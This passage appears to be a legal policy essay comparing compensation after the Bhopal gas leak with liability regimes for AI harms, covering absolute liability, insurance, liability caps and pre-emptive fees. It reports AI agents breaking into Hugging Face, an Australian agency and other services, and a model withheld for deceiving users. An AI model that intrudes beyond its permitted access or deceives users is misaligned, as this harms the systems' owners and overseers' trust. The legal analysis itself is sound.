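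Australia's prime minister, Albanese, promised in September that OpenAI would face legal consequences after a hack, as Combs reported in *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (2026), but the law was still a problem. In November he did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law. His government now plans a regulator that could punish AI companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly. A government review also suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. This offence would address cases where a developer could argue that its model acted on its own initiative, a defence nobody could have raised about the chemical at Bhopal.

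### Harm across borders

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cases like this will become more common because companies build, adapt and use AI systems in different countries. Tran draws on nuclear power, vaccines, financial crises and environmental damage, and does not discuss Bhopal. But one hypothetical example closely resembles the Bhopal dispute over parent and subsidiary. In it, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free model from an American company such as Meta, and the chatbot gives people wrong advice. The local firm's liability may be fairly clear, but the law on the American developer's share is unsettled.

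Union Carbide owned most of its subsidiary and could have ordered it to turn the refrigeration back on, whereas a developer that has released a model for anyone to download may not know who is using it. The developer's claim that it doesn't control the local firm is therefore more believable than Union Carbide's was, but the patients have just as little chance of making the developer pay.

Tran also describes how European countries handle claims after a nuclear accident. Victims generally have to sue in the country where the accident happened, just as Keenan sent the Bhopal claims to India. But under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, the plant's operator is liable without proof of fault. Private insurance covers at least €700 million, backed by at least €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together. If Bhopal's victims had had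 a similar guarantee, the choice of court would have mattered much less. Tran doubts that the model would transfer easily to AI, where it is unclear who counts as the operator, and the firm closest to the harm may be a start-up with little money.

### Whether shared danger makes companies careful

The comparison with Bhopal is weakest on physical distance. Gas from the Bhopal plant could not have reached Union Carbide's headquarters, but a popular AI model is used around the world, including in its developer's own offices. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI's agents tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's website. If a company lost control of a much more powerful system, its own staff and their families could be among the victims.

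An AI company's systems could harm its own executives and staff, which ought to make it more careful than Union Carbide was. For the worst outcomes, it may. An executive who believes that a system could kill everyone has a personal reason to hold it back. That reason is much weaker for ordinary harms. Few AI executives, for example, expect to be jailed because facial recognition software misidentified them. If a company employs 5,000 people and its model exposes a billion people, including its staff, to the same small risk, the staff bear 0.0005% of the total risk, while the company keeps the revenue.

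Bhopal also shows that people can be careless about a danger they share. The supervisor who assumed the leak was water and put off dealing with it until after a tea break was at the plant himself. AI executives who consider a disaster very unlikely, or who expect a rival to build the same system anyway, may take a risk that endangers them too.

Union leaders at Bhopal lost their jobs after workers protested about safety. Skilled AI researchers are harder to replace, so their employers may take their fears more seriously.

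OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 gives only slight evidence either way. In September it decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model tended to deceive users. Many of those users would have been Americans, but deceiving customers is also bad for business. The review that uncovered the Australian breach began only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Hugging Face had noticed that intrusion and made it public five days before OpenAI confirmed it. The Australian agency did not know about its own breach until OpenAI told it.

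## Liability and compensation for one gas leak and for many kinds of AI harm

India sued Union Carbide for $3.3 billion, and in February 1989 the company agreed to pay $470 million, about a seventh of that. The claims courts later accepted 573,485 claims, so the settlement works out at about $820 for each successful claim.

The payments were larger in rupees because India's central bank kept most of the money in dollars while the rupee fell, and the fund earned interest. Victims received 30.6 billion rupees in two rounds, or about 53,000 rupees per claim, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023). But the claims courts started work only in 1992, and the second round followed a court order in 2004, almost twenty years after the leak.

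### How the judges reached $470 million

Cassels recounts that on 14 February 1989, Chief Justice R. S. Pathak interrupted a government lawyer and ordered Union Carbide to pay. Both sides had probably agreed on the figure beforehand, because they accepted it so quickly. Union Carbide had offered $350 million in 1986 and was willing to add only interest. The court later justified the total with estimates of the number of victims that turned out to be badly wrong.

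| Type of claim | Number the court assumed in 1989 | Number accepted by October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 3,000 | 5,479 |
| Injury of the utmost severity | 2,000 | 23 |
| Permanent disability | 30,000 | 5,125 |
| Temporary disability | 20,000 | 34,343 |
| Minor injury | 50,000 | 527,727 |

If the court's estimate of 105,000 dead and injured had been right, each victim would have received about $4,500 on average. Critics at the time pointed to the American asbestos company Johns-Manville, which had settled with 60,000 victims for $2.5 billion, or about $42,000 each. The Bhopal payments were not unusually low by Indian standards, though. Successful plaintiffs in Galanter's sample of Indian injury and damage cases recovered 15,159 rupees on average.

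India had reasons to settle. The government thought a trial and appeals could take another 15 to 25 years, Union Carbide had hinted that it would fight any Indian judgment in the American courts, and an election was approaching. The judges said they were acting because victims needed urgent help, but the settlement did not provide that help urgently. Janata Weekly reports that from 1990 the government paid about 500,000 residents 200 rupees a month from its own budget while the settlement money stayed in the bank.

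### The convictions and the attempt to reopen the settlement

The settlement originally ended the criminal cases too. In October 1991 the Supreme Court upheld the payment but allowed prosecutions to resume, as the Los Angeles Times' *India Court Affirms Bhopal Deal but Lifts U.S. Firm's Immunity* reported. In 1996 the court found too little evidence for a charge of culpable homicide, according to a case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law. In June 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted seven former executives of the Indian subsidiary, all of them Indian, of the lesser offence of causing death by negligence and sentenced each to two years in prison. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's American chairman, never stood trial.

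That December the Indian government asked the Supreme Court to increase the settlement. Its petition sought more than $1 billion, according to the Open University's *Bhopal 2023*. Union Carbide answered that it had paid on time to end all claims, and that no court had found it liable. It argued that to undo the settlement, India would have to return the $470 million with interest and prove its case at trial. The company also said that only the number of minor injuries had risen greatly, because India had chosen to compensate more people once it had money to spare. Dow's *Government of India Curative Petition* adds that Dow, which now owns Union Carbide, became a shareholder only in 2001.

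Victims' groups dispute the word "minor". Most claimants had no medical records and could prove only that they had lived in an affected district, so officials put them in the lowest category. Janata Weekly argues that each victim received less than a fifth of what the settlement had intended, because a fund meant for 105,000 people was divided among more than 573,000.

In March 2023 India's Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement. The Indian government had not alleged fraud, had opposed victims' earlier attempts to get more, and had once told the court that claimants were receiving more than the law would normally award. The court had also ruled in 1991 that the government must cover any shortfall. The company's contractual case is strong. But the surplus in the settlement fund is poor evidence that the settlement was fair, since any fund will have money left over if the awards are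 small enough.

### Absolute liability

India's best-known legal response to industrial disasters, the rule of absolute liability, came from a leak in Delhi a year after Bhopal. Oleum, a corrosive gas, escaped from the Shriram fertiliser factory, killing one person and injuring hundreds. In December 1986 the Supreme Court used the case to establish that a company carrying on a hazardous activity must compensate everyone it harms, even if it took all reasonable care.

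Absolute liability goes further than the strict liability that India had inherited from English law. Under strict liability, victims did not have to prove carelessness, but a company could escape liability by showing that a stranger had deliberately caused the damage. Union Carbide's claim that a saboteur caused the leak might have worked as a defence under that rule, but absolute liability would have made it irrelevant. The judges reasoned that only the company has the resources to find hazards and guard against them. They also wanted damages to rise with the company's size and capacity, to deter large companies, according to a case summary from the United Nations Environment Programme.

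No court applied the doctrine of absolute liability to Bhopal in a final judgment. In 1991 India's Supreme Court treated the doctrine as a risk to the victims, because American law recognised strict but not absolute liability, and an American court might have refused to enforce an Indian judgment based on it. An Indian court that held an American AI developer absolutely liable could face the same problem, since most of the developer's assets would be abroad.

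Parliament passed the Public Liability Insurance Act in 1991, which required companies that handle hazardous substances to insure against harm to the public. Victims could claim relief without proving fault and could still sue for more. The Act set relief for a death at 25,000 rupees, little more than a tenth of the 233,000 rupees that the Bhopal settlement had allowed on average. Bhattacharjee writes in *Rewriting an industrial hazards law that followed the Bhopal gas leak* that successive governments did little to make companies buy adequate cover.

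### Whether AI developers should pay without proof of carelessness

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wants American courts to treat advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, like blasting with dynamite. Anyone who carries on such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, bases his argument on OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 and does not mention Bhopal. OpenAI was testing an advanced model with few safeguards when it broke into Hugging Face and several other services. The company took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The known loss was small, consisting of answers to a test of hacking skill.

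Porcaro would let victims recover the full sum from either the company hosting a model or the person using it. Judges would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the ultrahazardous label for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, whereas a breach usually causes a loss of data or money. Opponents add that experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is, while everyone agrees that dynamite is dangerous.

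The Hugging Face case is also an awkward example for the doctrine, which exists for dangers that remain after every precaution. OpenAI had taken few precautions, so a victim might have won an ordinary negligence claim. Bhopal's victims might have too, because so many of the plant's safeguards were out of order. In both cases, removing the need to prove fault would mainly make the lawsuit shorter and cheaper.

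In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues see more promise in negligence. American courts ask what precautions were reasonable, and these may go beyond what an industry usually does. In a 1932 case, few tugboats carried a working radio, but the court held that a tugboat owner had breached the duty of care by not having one, since a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI safety standards could therefore already carry legal weight, and that a developer with good records could use them to show that it had been careful. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay despite those records.

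However, negligence puts a heavy burden of proof on victims. At Bhopal, they would have had to prove what Union Carbide should have done and that its failure to do it caused the leak, even though experts still disagree about how the water got in. One compromise is to presume that the developer was careless unless it can show otherwise. This would still reward careful companies, but it would move the burden of proof to the side that holds the evidence.

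Indian writing on AI discusses statutes more than absolute liability. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) argues that India's consumer law is broad enough to cover a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice. But that law compensates consumers, and the people living around the Bhopal plant were not its customers. *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime*, an Indian law firm's report by Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka, proposes assigning liability according to how much control each company had over a system, and suggests protecting developers that obtain safety certification. The report excludes tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, and therefore absolute liability. A court would have to decide that running an AI model is a hazardous activity before it could apply that doctrine to a developer.

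### Companies that could not pay

None of these rules helps if the company is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so it expects to pay at most $0.5 billion. The remaining 95% of the expected harm falls on other people.

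A safety measure that costs $600 million and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. It would save the company only $250 million, because the company can lose no more than its assets. The company would therefore not buy it if it cared only about its own money. Absolute liability would not change this, because it makes a case easier to win without adding to the company's assets.

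*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance, drawing on nuclear power rather than Bhopal. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable, without proof of fault, for events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. Only they would be liable, up to a legal cap. If the developer in the example had to carry $200 billion of cover, a fair premium for the 1% risk would be about $2 billion. The $600 million safety measure would halve that premium, saving the developer $1 billion, so it would now be worth buying.

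Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a liability cap favors the industry less than it appears to. A cap well above the company's assets, backed by insurance, would give victims more than unlimited liability would if the company had no money. Without a cap, insurers might charge more than any developer could afford. Trout also expects insurers to inspect the companies they cover, as nuclear insurers do. At Bhopal, an insurer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would have had good reason to check that the plant had fixed the hazards found in the 1982 audit.

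A liability cap doesn't reduce the damage, so someone must bear the losses above it. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers in the United States cover roughly the first $500 million of the cost of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry together covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. India also became the insurer of last resort for Bhopal, but only after the disaster, so it had never charged Union Carbide a fee or set safety conditions in return for coverage.

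Companies may also take less care if they expect the government to rescue them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a rescue would require a disaster large enough to force the government to act and an AI industry too important to let fail.

### Comparing the gas leak with AI harms

Compensation for Bhopal should have been fairly simple, because the harm came from one source at one moment, with a known physical cause and victims whom officials could identify. AI harms share these features to very different degrees.

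| Harm | One source | One moment | Known cause | Identifiable victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal gas leak | Yes | Yes | Yes, although the route of the water is disputed | Mostly, by where they lived |
| AI agent's breach, once traced | Yes | Hours or days | Yes, if the logs survive | Yes |
| Death linked to a chatbot | One product among other influences | Often months | Disputed | Yes |
| Job losses | Many companies | Years | Mixed with other economic causes | Mostly only in statistics |
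| Catastrophe beyond the reach of law | Possibly | Possibly | Perhaps nobody left to investigate | Possibly everyone |

A traced breach is the AI harm most like Bhopal. It is easier to handle in one respect, because computer logs can record each step. But the developer may hold those logs, and the victim may not know of the breach until the developer reports it, as in the Australian case.

If someone dies after months of talking to a chatbot, the family knows which company ran the product, but the company could blame the death on an illness, a family crisis or another website. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. The developer, the maker of the app and the user may also share responsibility. Under strict liability, the family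 would not have to prove carelessness, but would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death.

The comparison with Bhopal does not fit job losses. A translator who loses work to AI usually cannot tell which model was responsible, and someone who was never hired has no lost job to point to. Losing work to a better or cheaper competitor is also not normally a legal wrong. Tran describes funds that pay people injured by vaccines regardless of who was at fault, but warns that a publicly funded version for AI could make taxpayers cover the losses while companies keep the profits. Unemployment insurance or retraining, paid for by a tax on the AI industry, would suit job losses better than lawsuits.

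### The slower harms at Bhopal

The Bhopal leak also caused diffuse harms, and victims had the most trouble getting compensation for these. Many survivors later developed breathing problems, tuberculosis or failing eyesight. Doctors could see that illness had increased but, as Cassels explains, could not tell which cases the gas had caused.

Later surveys also leave it unclear how much illness and death the gas caused. In 2010, among people aged 45 to 64, 45% of those in severely exposed areas were ill, compared with 28% in mildly exposed areas and 14% in areas the gas had not reached, as one would expect if the gas was responsible. But death rates in 2021 were 14% above the expected level in the severely exposed areas and 27% above it in the mildly exposed ones. The frailest people in the worst areas may already have died, or poverty may explain part of the excess, and a court deciding one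 person's claim could not tell whether either explanation applied.

In 1991 India's Supreme Court told the government to buy eight years of medical insurance for about 100,000 residents who had no symptoms yet but might fall ill later. The government never did, and in 2023 the court called this "gross negligence".

The settlement dealt even worse with polluted soil and groundwater. Campaigners blame waste that the factory left behind, some of it from before the leak. The 1989 calculation included money for lost livestock but none for cleaning up the site. India asked for clean-up costs in its 2010 petition, and the court refused because the damage had been foreseeable at the time of the settlement. On its *site remediation* page, Dow says that the pollution is unrelated to the leak and that the state government is responsible for the clean-up. Residents with unsafe water have therefore had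 to wait for help, because the company says it has settled and the state was slow to act.

### When no court or company is left

An AI catastrophe could destroy the courts and the company, or kill the people who would have sued, so the threat of a lawsuit afterwards would not deter anyone. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages for lesser harms that indicate a risk of catastrophe.

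For example, the developer with $50 billion would avoid paying for $9.5 billion of its $10 billion expected harm. Suppose the same weakness also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident first. Punitive damages of $47.5 billion for that accident would make up the difference, since 20% of $47.5 billion is $9.5 billion. But if the smaller accident were only 10% likely, the damages would have to be $95 billion, which the company could not pay either.

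Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections to Weil's proposal:

- Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might breach the constitutional right to due process.
- Lesser harms that reliably point to a catastrophe may be hard to find.
- Judges and juries would have to guess how closely the two were connected, and their guesses would vary widely.
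- Companies might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make their systems safer.

Bhopal gives some support to both sides. Three years before the disaster, a leak at the plant caused a lesser harm, the death of a worker named Ashraf Mohammed Khan, and a large enough penalty might have made Union Carbide examine the plant more closely. But that leak was of phosgene, not MIC. A court in 1982 would have had to decide how much it could infer from his death about the danger MIC posed to the whole city.

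Trout instead proposes charging developers before anything goes wrong. Each would pay the government a fee for every large training run, and the fee would rise with the estimated risk of disaster. The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. Developers would still have a motive to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee.

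The scheme depends on whether experts can estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and Trout accepts that the survey method needs more testing. If a disaster killed everyone, the fee could not compensate anyone, so its only use would be to make developers more careful.
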